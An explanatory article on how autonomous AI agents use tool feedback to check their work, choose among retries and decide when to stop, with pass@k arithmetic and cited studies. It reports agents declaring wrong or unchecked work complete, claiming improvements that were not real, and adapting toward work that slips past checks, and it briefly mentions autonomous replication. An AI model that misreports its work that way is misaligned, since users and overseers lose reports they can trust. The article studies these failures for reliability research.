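# How autonomous AI agents check their own work through environment feedback, and what this means for retries

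## Agents, repeated attempts and the need for a selector

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or contacting a web service, and returns the result as text. The model then chooses its next action. People give agents jobs that take many such steps, especially in software, and often let them work unsupervised.

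An agent working unsupervised needs a way to find out whether its work succeeded. It relies mostly on environment feedback, which is what tools and outside systems return after an action, such as an error message, a test result, the contents of a file or a server's reply. In-loop verification means using that feedback during the task to judge whether a step or the whole task has succeeded. This is important for retries because extra attempts are of little use without a way to tell which ones worked.

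### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. Codex first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single job can involve hundreds of these calls. Codex sends the whole history each time, and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long. After that, an error message from early in the job may remain only in condensed form.

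Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent runs the project's tests, and the output shows one failing test and the line where it failed. The agent changes the line and runs the tests again. Now a different test fails, because the change made the function misread leap years. The agent edits the line once more, all the tests pass, and it tells the user that it has fixed the bug.

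The loop ends there because the model wrote a message instead of requesting another tool. In the basic design, this is the only stopping rule, and no separate step checks the work first. The message is a submission, in which the agent hands in an answer or declares the work done. It can be wrong, for example if none of the project's tests covered the date format the user had complained about.

### Three things that people call a retry

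The date example contains the smallest kind of retry, in which the agent issues a new command within the same run. It has just seen the error, its earlier steps are still in the prompt, and the files are as it left them. Agents change the state of their environment as they work, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a new command starts with any damage the previous one did as well as any useful work.

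An agent can also submit more than once within a single run, if the test setup lets it continue after it declares the work done. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one version of their experiment, the agent received the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission, so it had to judge for itself whether its answer was right or needed revising. In the other, it received correctness feedback, a message from outside the agent on whether the submission was right, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one.

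An agent can also start over with a clean copy of the task and no memory of earlier tries. McFadyen and colleagues ran five of these fresh runs per task in each version. They can run in parallel, and a mistake in one cannot carry over to the next. But no run learns from the others, and the agent ends up with several finished attempts and nothing to show which one is good.

Results for one kind of retry do not necessarily apply to another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in a review of capability metrics that scores at different points in a single long run are comparable with scores from separate runs of different lengths only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to come. An agent that knows it has a week may well begin differently from one that knows it has a day. Every retry also uses part of the token budget, the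 limit evaluators set on how much text a model may read and write.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise a set of fresh runs. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

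Say an agent runs one task five times and succeeds three times. Five runs make ten possible pairs. Only one pair consists of the two failures, so nine pairs in ten contain a success and pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. The plain success rate is 0.6, and it equals both measures when k is 1. For n runs of a task with c successes, the general estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

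and evaluators average them over all the tasks in a benchmark.

As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, sometimes sharply. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent handles orders and returns for a simulated customer, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try in 2024, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have managed some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

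Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could have told which attempt was correct. To compute it, a grader compares all k attempts with the right answer, which the agent's user normally doesn't have. In the example above, a user who receives two finished pieces of work and cannot tell them apart has to pick blindly, and will be right 60% of the time, the same as with a single run. Reaching 0.9 requires a selector, meaning whoever or whatever picks the successful attempt out of several. It therefore makes sense to read pass@k as an upper limit on what retries can deliver. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes this as a common interpretation.

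Cost estimates depend on the same assumption. METR's review describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the price of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in four, a correct result costs $8 on average. This holds only if something recognises the first success, so that the attempts can stop there.

### Large Language Monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model tries the same problem thousands of times, starting from scratch each time. It distinguishes coverage from precision. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Precision is how often one can identify the correct sample among all those generated.

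Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold, on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each sample was a whole agent run with many steps. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one run and 56% with at least one of 250 runs. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Coverage amounted to success here because a test suite identified the working fixes. The benchmark supplied those tests, but someone who has just received a bug report often has no test for it yet.

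Without an automatic check, the extra samples helped little. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and with reward models, which are separate models trained to score answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems at least once after 100 samples and 98.44% after 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Brown and colleagues report in their abstract that these methods level off beyond several hundred samples, but in the body of the paper they give a figure of roughly 100.

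Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to the school problems and judged over 90% of them sound, so the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. A selector could in principle have identified the good samples, but the selectors of the time did not.

Voting stops improving because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples doesn't change which answer is most common. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' logs and showed formally that, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it. On the school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a coverage of 1.00, while voting accuracy levelled off at 0.87. On a separate set of logs, with a much smaller model and harder problems, coverage was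 0.88 and voting accuracy was 0.45, with little change in the vote after 64 samples.

The selector's effect is clearest when the samples stay fixed and only the selector changes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares selectors this way for a small model that answers each school mathematics problem 32 times. A perfect selector gets 77% of the problems right, and majority voting gets about 46%. A selector that judges answers no better than chance gets 21%, the same as generating only one answer.

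Drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely to appear, but no easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for a simple mathematical model and concludes that reliable selection needs an additional signal, such as the result of executing code, a test or a proof checker. Agents can run such checks themselves, which gives them an advantage over the models that Brown and colleagues sampled on mathematics problems.

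### A person, an outside program or the agent itself

A person is the obvious selector. A developer can ask for four versions of a change, read them and keep the best. This works if the developer has time to read all four and can tell which one is right, but it uses up the attention the agent was supposed to save.

An outside program, if someone has built one, can choose among the attempts. It may be a test suite, a proof checker or another language model, and any of these can be wrong about a particular piece of work. Language models used this way have improved a good deal since 2024. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the records of two runs side by side and score both on a fine scale, because ordinary coarse scores produced ties in 27% of comparisons. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the selector run its own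 checks in a copy of the environment the agent left behind.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs of each task. All five runs were good for 50 tasks and none was good for three, so the choice of run mattered only for the other 36. With the same underlying model, reading the records led to a good run in 24 of those 36 tasks, and running checks did so in 30. Running checks therefore yielded a good run for 80 of the 89 tasks, where a perfect selector would have reached 86. The scoring was slightly generous, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs was good. Even so, the gap is far smaller than the one on MATH in 2024, though much of that is because these agents usually succeed on most of their runs.

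The remaining option is for the agent to choose among its own runs. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models as agents on searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four raised pass@k by about half on average. When the agents had to choose among their own runs, they got only part of that gain, and in some cases they did worse with more runs to choose from. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did not help. Li and colleagues suspect that models can assess their own way of working more easily than another model's. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

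An agent faces the problem even in a single run, because each time it decides that a job is finished, it acts as selector over its own latest attempt. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs by four models over 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. If nothing in the environment alerted the agent, the rest were silent misses, meaning wrong work submitted as complete with no sign of a mistake.

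A missed failure wastes some time when a person or a good test suite checks the work afterwards, but it can ruin the whole job when an agent works alone, because the next step builds on the failed one. Such an agent has to notice its own failures in order to retry and recognise a success in order to stop. The selector therefore matters for two activities that AI risk assessors watch closely, autonomous replication and resource acquisition. Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine without human help. The agent has to get the copy running as well as transfer the files. Resource acquisition means that an agent obtains money, accounts or computing power, which it might need for replication, for instance to rent a machine for the copy.

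## What tool outputs tell an agent, and how it decides to continue, retry or stop

After every action, an agent has to judge from the text it gets back whether the action worked and what to do next. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use computers or control robots, describes this as turning evidence into a verdict, such as continue, success, retry, replan or fail. Only three of the 64 benchmarks in the survey test this judgment directly, and most score only the final result. An agent that does bad work can therefore get the same score as one that does good work and then ruins it by misreading its feedback.

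### Kinds of feedback

The most common feedback is an exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes, often together with an error message. Zero normally means the program ended without reporting an error, but the work may still be unfinished. Jarmak points out that a test runner can find no tests and return zero anyway, and that in a chain of commands a later success can hide an earlier failure. A nonzero code can also be harmless. For example, the search tool grep returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the desired result. Error messages are more useful than codes alone because they often include the file, line or setting that caused the problem.

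Agents notice explicit errors far more reliably than wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and planted a single tool fault in most trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% probably overstates how often they detected the fault, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Instructing the agents to check each result made no difference. The models date from around 2025, and current ones may do better.

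Tools can also return errors that look like content. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a stored web error page for the document it had requested and wrote a confident analysis of it. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

An agent can get better evidence by reading back the state it meant to change, for example by opening the calendar after adding an appointment. This proves that the entry exists at that moment, but not that it is the right one or that it will last. Reading back could reveal many failures. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to calendars, notes, email and similar tools in 95.4% of failed runs. An unchanged state is harder to interpret. It may mean that the action had no effect, that the effect is late or that something else is masking it (Su, 2026, *Actively Obtaining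 Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*). An agent that finds no appointment should perhaps look again before adding a second one.

A test runs the work on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the test is right, a pass proves only that the work behaves correctly on those inputs in that environment. A failure usually comes with the input, the expected result and the actual result, which gives the agent something specific to fix.

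Some tasks produce a number, such as a program's running time or a model's accuracy. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train small language models to do well on a given test, with up to ten hours on one graphics processor. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming. The untrained model solved none of 20 sample problems. The first round of training hit a time limit after almost six hours, so the agent cut the training data to about a tenth and tried again. The new model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. Near the end of its time, the agent trained once more on a larger sample, reached 37.3% and kept that version.

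The agent could use the scores to choose the better version itself. METR staff member joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that this also holds for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which agents can usually see their score as they work. A simple program could run several short attempts there and keep the best. But a score rarely comes with a pass mark, and the agent could not tell from a score of 37.3% whether another day of work would have raised it to 40% or 70%. Scores from small samples are also noisy. With 20 problems, a single lucky answer raises the score by five percentage points.

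A score is only useful if it is used to decide which changes the agent keeps. Jarmak reports an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 rounds, although the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. The system accepted every claim and lost 19% of the best result it had reached.

A few kinds of results contain everything needed to check them. A program can check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the assumptions, unless the program has a bug. The formal statement may still not mean what the person intended. Similarly, an agent can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. On such tasks, it can retry as often as its budget allows and stop at the first accepted result. Many failed attempts at a proof are only weak evidence that none exists, because the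 agent may not have found it.

The feedback closest to the user's actual goal is often how other people respond, such as whether a maintainer accepts a change, a customer pays, or a company approves an application. These responses can take weeks, so the agent's run may end before they arrive, and some never come. They can also mislead. For example, a maintainer may reject a correct change because the project doesn't need it.

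### Comparing the signals

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. It can accept wrong work (a false pass), which can lead an agent to stop before the job is done, or reject correct work (a false alarm), which can lead the agent to try to fix something that already works. The table compares the kinds of feedback on these errors and on the other properties that affect a retry.

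| Feedback | Typical false pass | Typical false alarm | Detail | Delay and cost | Can the agent undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code or error message | The command ran but did nothing useful | A harmless warning or an empty search | Low for a code, often high for a message | Immediate, almost free | Depends on the command |
| Reading back the state | The entry exists but is wrong | The change has not appeared yet | Shows what is there now | Usually seconds, cheap | Often, if the agent saved the old state |
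| Test | No test covers the broken part | An outdated expected result | High if it shows expected and actual results | Seconds to hours | Usually, if it works in a copy |
| Numerical score | A lucky sample, or a score that misses part of the goal | An unlucky sample | Low, since a number gives no cause | Minutes to hours, sometimes expensive | Usually, by returning to an earlier version |
| Formal proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one | A sound argument with a small gap | High, down to the failing step | Usually quick once the proof exists | Yes, since nothing outside changes |
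| Other people's reactions | Someone approves without looking closely | A rejection for an unrelated reason | Varies, sometimes none | Days or weeks, and other people's time | Often not |

Whether an action can be undone determines how good the feedback has to be. An agent that works in a copy of the files can try a change, check the result and revert it. An agent about to send a payment or delete the only copy of a file needs evidence beforehand that the action is right.

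### An example

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a small booking service online. Customers should be able to book through a web page, and the bookings must survive a machine restart.

The agent runs the start command, which exits with code zero. This shows that the command finished without reporting an error, but not much more, so the agent continues and requests the page.

The reply is error 500, the standard code for a fault inside a web server. Getting a reply means the connection works, but the reply doesn't include the cause of the fault. Restarting the service now would mean retrying without knowing what went wrong, so the agent reads the server's log instead, which is quick and changes nothing.

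A line in the log shows that the database location is missing from the settings. The agent can fix this itself, so it creates a database file in the machine's temporary folder, adds the file's location to the settings and restarts the service. This retry differs from the previous attempt only in that it fixes the problem shown in the log.

The page now loads, but that doesn't show that bookings work, so the agent makes a test booking and looks for it in the database. The booking is there. With all the latest feedback positive, the agent tells the user that the service is ready.

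The agent has missed the second requirement. The bookings are in the temporary folder, which this machine empties whenever it restarts. No test covers this, and no error will appear until someone restarts the machine, so the agent's report is a silent miss. The feedback worked well while something was visibly broken, because each failure led to the next useful observation. Once nothing was visibly broken, the agent needed to go back to the request, list its requirements and look for evidence of each one. It could have restarted the machine and checked whether the test booking was still there.

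### Faults in the work, the environment and the check

The same error 500 could have had different causes. Jarmak distinguishes faults in the work, the environment and the check, and argues that a system should identify which kind occurred before it allows another attempt.

The missing setting was a fault in the work, so the agent was right to change the work. If the database server had been down, the fault would have been in the environment, and the agent should have restored the server or waited, then repeated the same attempt. Editing the booking code would only have added a new problem. If the agent had requested the page from an old address where a broken earlier version was still running, the fault would have been in the check, and the agent should have corrected the address without changing the service.

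Blaming the work when the check is wrong is especially harmful. If a test expects the wrong result, each revision that comes closer to passing moves the work further from correct behaviour, while looking like progress to the agent.

An agent can often tell these cases apart with little extra work. It can run the same check on a version known to work. If the check fails there too, the new work is probably not the cause. It can also repeat the check without changing anything. A different result suggests an unstable environment or an unreliable check.

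### When to retry

Jarmak's rule is to allow another attempt when an outside observation has added to the evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. Temporary environment faults are a partial exception, because an identical request may succeed once the network recovers. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), repeating a call is appropriate only when repetition is safe. If an agent meets an error it cannot fix, such as denied permission, it should stop and tell the user.

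Retrying after a timeout needs more care because the action may already have succeeded. If an agent orders a spare part and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the shop may already have the order, and a second request could produce two parts and two bills. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) addresses this by adding a small program between the agent and its tools. After an uncertain result, the program looks for the intended outcome, and the agent retries only if that outcome is absent. This made agents more reliable without any change to the model, but the program needs something to check, such as a list of recent orders.

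Agents don't always learn much between attempts. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault in up to 22.2% of cases, though rarely with exactly the same input. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, some agents repeatedly submitted the same answer.

### Stopping too early

Some agents stop because they misjudge their task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a whole research project to carry out. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis. It then said it was ready for its next instruction, and the run ended without any experiments.

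Others stop because they overlook feedback. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents files with millions of items to label. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file and received the first 49 lines, followed by a warning that the output was incomplete. It concluded that the file held 49 items, labelled those and declared the task complete after using about 1% of its token budget.

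PostTrainBench shows early stopping on a larger scale. The agents had ten hours and a script that displayed the time remaining, yet many stopped far sooner. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and joelbkr gives an average of around two to four hours for Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models. GPT-5.3 Codex ran for an average of only 53 minutes at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%. At the high setting, it ran for 1 hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

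It is less clear how much the agents would have gained from the unused hours. Among agents running on the same software, those that ran longer tended to score higher, but this may be because better agents find more to do. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at its high reasoning setting than at medium, despite running almost an hour and a half longer. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5's scores levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. So some agents probably stopped when more time would have helped. This may be partly because the tasks have no pass mark to show that the work is finished.

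Newer models do better under the same limit. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the 23.2% that Rank and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6. The run times above come from agents of late 2025 and early 2026, so they may not hold for current ones.

When an agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left, evaluators can reasonably treat this as an easily fixed failure rather than a limit on the model's ability. A little training, or a reminder to check the work and of how much budget remains, may fix it. Joelbkr similarly argues that agents' PostTrainBench scores probably understate their ability.

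A stricter remedy is to require evidence that the work is done before the agent may stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a rule on 66 runs that began with the work incomplete. The comparison system ended 40 of them early without support for the claim that the work was done, while the rule prevented all such endings. However, an agent that has to keep going may still not finish. Across these runs and another 66 in which the evidence already justified stopping, the rule raised properly supported completions only from 92 to 97 out of 132.

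### Continuing too long

The opposite mistake is to continue after the work is done. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of agents' bug-fixing runs. They later ran each version through the hidden tests, which are used for grading and which the agent cannot see or run. In the successful runs of two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 54% and 36%.

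Agents spent about half or more of these extra steps on checks such as running tests. Much of this checking was reasonable, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests doesn't know it has succeeded, and Cim and colleagues cite work showing that agents' own tests often accept wrong fixes. Still, in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent went on to break it and submitted the broken one. Stopping at the correct version would have saved those runs, but the agent would have needed the hidden tests to know when to stop. Saving a copy before each further edit is more realistic, but it only helps if the agent notices the damage.

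Agents are also slow to give up on work that is failing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed completed runs turn by turn, asking the same model at each turn how much more budget it would need or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their verdicts of "impossible" were still informative. Stopping at the first one would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

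In the worst case, nothing ends the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and identified 68 failures in which a step could repeat without a firm limit. In one case, a program kept asking the model for a plan until the program could read the reply, with no cap on attempts, time or tokens. A fixed cap prevents this. Jarmak also recommends stopping after repeated identical failures, which catches a stuck agent before it reaches the cap.

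### Whether it helps to show agents their budget

An agent given its remaining budget could in principle avoid both mistakes, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a note after every tool reply with the number of web searches and page visits left. Across three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 percentage points. Without the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 of its 100 searches on average, because it concluded it had found the answer or was stuck. With the note and a limit of ten searches, it did about as well as with a limit of 100 and no note.

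Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested explicit control of search budgets with three models and found that it helped unevenly, and that a larger budget did not always improve answers. In the labelling experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, agents could check their remaining time and tokens at any time, but 21 of 60 runs still hit the token limit, and eight of those had not produced the required output file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of items one call at a time and soon ran out of budget.

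Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the budget. Some scores rose sharply, such as Claude Opus 5's on detecting AI-written text, which went from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect. But 47 of the 60 runs still did worse than the same model labelling a sample of items one by one, compared with 48 before, so the budget was not the main obstacle for most agents. The eight runs that ended without an output file could have been graded if the agents had saved a rough version early on.

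## How the error rate of a check limits what retries can achieve

An agent that retries until a check accepts its work can fail by running out of attempts or by stopping at a wrong attempt that passes. Allowing more attempts makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. A calculation shows how accurate a check has to be for retries to help much.

### The retry formula

Suppose each attempt produces correct work with probability p. The check accepts wrong work with probability f (the false-pass rate) and rejects correct work with probability m (the false-alarm rate). The agent makes up to k fresh attempts and stops when the check accepts one. For now, the attempts are independent, and p, f and m are constant.

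The check can accept an attempt for two reasons. Either the work is right and the check raises no false alarm, which has probability p(1 − m), or the work is wrong and the check misses the fault, which has probability (1 − p)f. The chance that it accepts a given attempt is therefore

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

The check rejects all k attempts with probability (1 − q)^k, so it accepts one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When it does, the accepted work is right with probability p(1 − m)/q, however many attempts came before. Multiplying the two gives the chance of true success within k attempts:

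$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^k\right].$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a program that collects k candidates and picks one at random from those the check accepts. The table shows the formula's results for a hard task (p = 0.1) and a check that never raises false alarms.

| False-pass rate f | Success within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 10 | Within 30 | Upper limit | Wrong work accepted within 10 |
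|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 27% | 63% | 89% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% | 46% | 53% | 53% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 82% |

As k grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the expression approaches an upper limit of p(1 − m)/q. For f = 0.1, that limit is 0.1/0.19, or just under 53%, however many times the agent retries. For f = 0.5, the agent is close to its limit after three attempts, because by then the check has usually accepted an attempt.

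With a perfect check, the agent still fails in 35% of runs after ten attempts, but it can report each failure. With f = 0.1, it can report failure in only 12% of runs, and in another 42% it submits wrong work as finished.

The tolerable false-pass rate f depends on p, the agent's chance of succeeding on one attempt. To keep the limit at 90% or higher, f can be as high as 11% when p = 0.5, but only about 1.2% when p = 0.1 and 0.1% when p = 0.01. Retries therefore need the most accurate checks on hard tasks, where an agent also needs retries most. A low false-pass rate does little harm over a few attempts, though. Iyengar shows that over k attempts, false passes lower the chance of success by at most k times f, and in the table the loss at f = 0.01 is only two percentage points after ten attempts.

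False alarms are less serious if the agent can keep trying. A check that rejects half of all correct work but never accepts wrong work lowers the ten-attempt figure from 65% to 40%, and the limit stays at 100%. But if the check also has a false-pass rate of 0.1, the limit falls from 53% to 36%, because rejecting correct work leads to more attempts, each of which could produce wrong work that passes. An agent with only one attempt can't recover from a false alarm. Iyengar gives an example from software bug-fixing in which a language model judged each fix. With a single attempt per bug, submitting only the approved fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

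### Resampling with imperfect tests

The best-known study of this limit is Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write many short programs for two sets of simple coding tasks, accepted any that passed the original tests, and then graded those with much larger test suites. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try (its p).

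Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted answers are less likely to be right on later attempts. This can't happen in the simple formula, where every attempt has the same p. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. They modelled this for a check with f = 0.25, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 87% of attempts right on 58% of the tasks and 13% right on the rest. In this model, an accepted first attempt is right about 84% of the time, an accepted second attempt 58%, and an accepted third attempt 42%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should therefore give up after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero when wrong answers were very harmful.

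Iyengar later repeated part of this analysis and found an apparently opposite pattern. On one of the same benchmarks, the false-pass rate rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of accepted work that is wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong work that the check accepts. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer mistakes. For example, a model that is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015 has a limit of 88%, and one that is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31 has a limit of 95%. A false-pass rate measured on one model's work may therefore be too optimistic for a stronger model.

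The measured numbers come from small programming exercises and old models, so they are weak evidence about current agents. But the arithmetic implies a limit for any model, as long as f stays above zero and later attempts are no better than earlier ones.

### Checking each step or only the result

In a long task, it matters a lot where the checks are. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the result. The agent gets through all twenty with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

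If a perfect check covers only the final result and the agent may start over once, the agent's chance of success rises to 59%. If a perfect check follows every step and the agent may retry each step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.9975^20, or 95%. Allowing one retry per step also takes less work, about 21 steps on average, compared with about 33 when allowing one full restart. To reach 95% with full restarts, the agent would need up to seven complete runs.

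A step check can miss many errors and still match a final check. If it misses half of all wrong steps, one retry per step gives a 59% chance of completing the task correctly, the same as a perfect final check with one restart. The step check has few errors to miss because each step is right with probability p = 0.95.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the small model GPT-4.1 mini answered repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed every move correctly, although a model that errs on 1% of moves would typically fail after about a hundred. According to the paper's analysis, the cost rises exponentially with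 the number of moves the model makes between votes.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The prompt contained a correct strategy, and each move had one right answer. The model's errors also rarely coincided, and when Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Voting could therefore work as the check, but it can't on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

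Checks also take time and money, so checking after every step isn't always best, but checking less often leaves more work to redo after a failure. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the cheapest interval between checks. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the formula gave the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried.

A bad step check can be worse than none. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) states that a check helps only if the agent repairs more errors than the number of correct steps it breaks in response to false alarms. In the earlier twenty-step example, if a check catches 80% of errors and the agent repairs half of those, this rescues 2% of steps. But if the check also flags 10% of correct steps and the agent breaks 30% of those while trying to fix them, almost 3% of steps are ruined. The chance of completing the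 task then falls from 36% without the check to 30% with it.

### When attempts are not alike

An agent that reads a useful error message should do better on its next attempt. If its chance of success, p, rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3, the agent succeeds within three attempts 50% of the time under a perfect check, compared with 27% if p stays at 0.1. This is the main reason to expect more from an agent that learns from feedback than from a model that starts afresh every time.

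But the same feedback can raise f. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a system that adapts to a check's verdicts can drift towards work that exploits the check's weaknesses, even if the check is reliable on isolated answers. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that each retry gives faulty work another chance to pass. If the work stays wrong and each version has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that the check will accept one within ten attempts. The chance is higher if the agent is also learning what gets past the check.

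Retrying within the same run does not always raise p. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of published evidence, finds moderate support for the claim that errors make later errors more likely.

Some tasks are beyond the agent, however often it retries. Suppose it solves half of its tasks 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10%, as in the table, but even with a perfect check it can never solve more than 50% of the tasks. Ten attempts solve 45% of them, instead of the 65% they would solve if every task had a 10% chance, and nearly all further attempts go to tasks the agent will never solve. With an imperfect check, any answer accepted on those tasks is a false acceptance.

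Iyengar reports this pattern in real models. On a set of 128 competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of tries on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to a different system has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Of the 500 real software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, all 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed to fix the same 26.

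### Steps that cannot be undone

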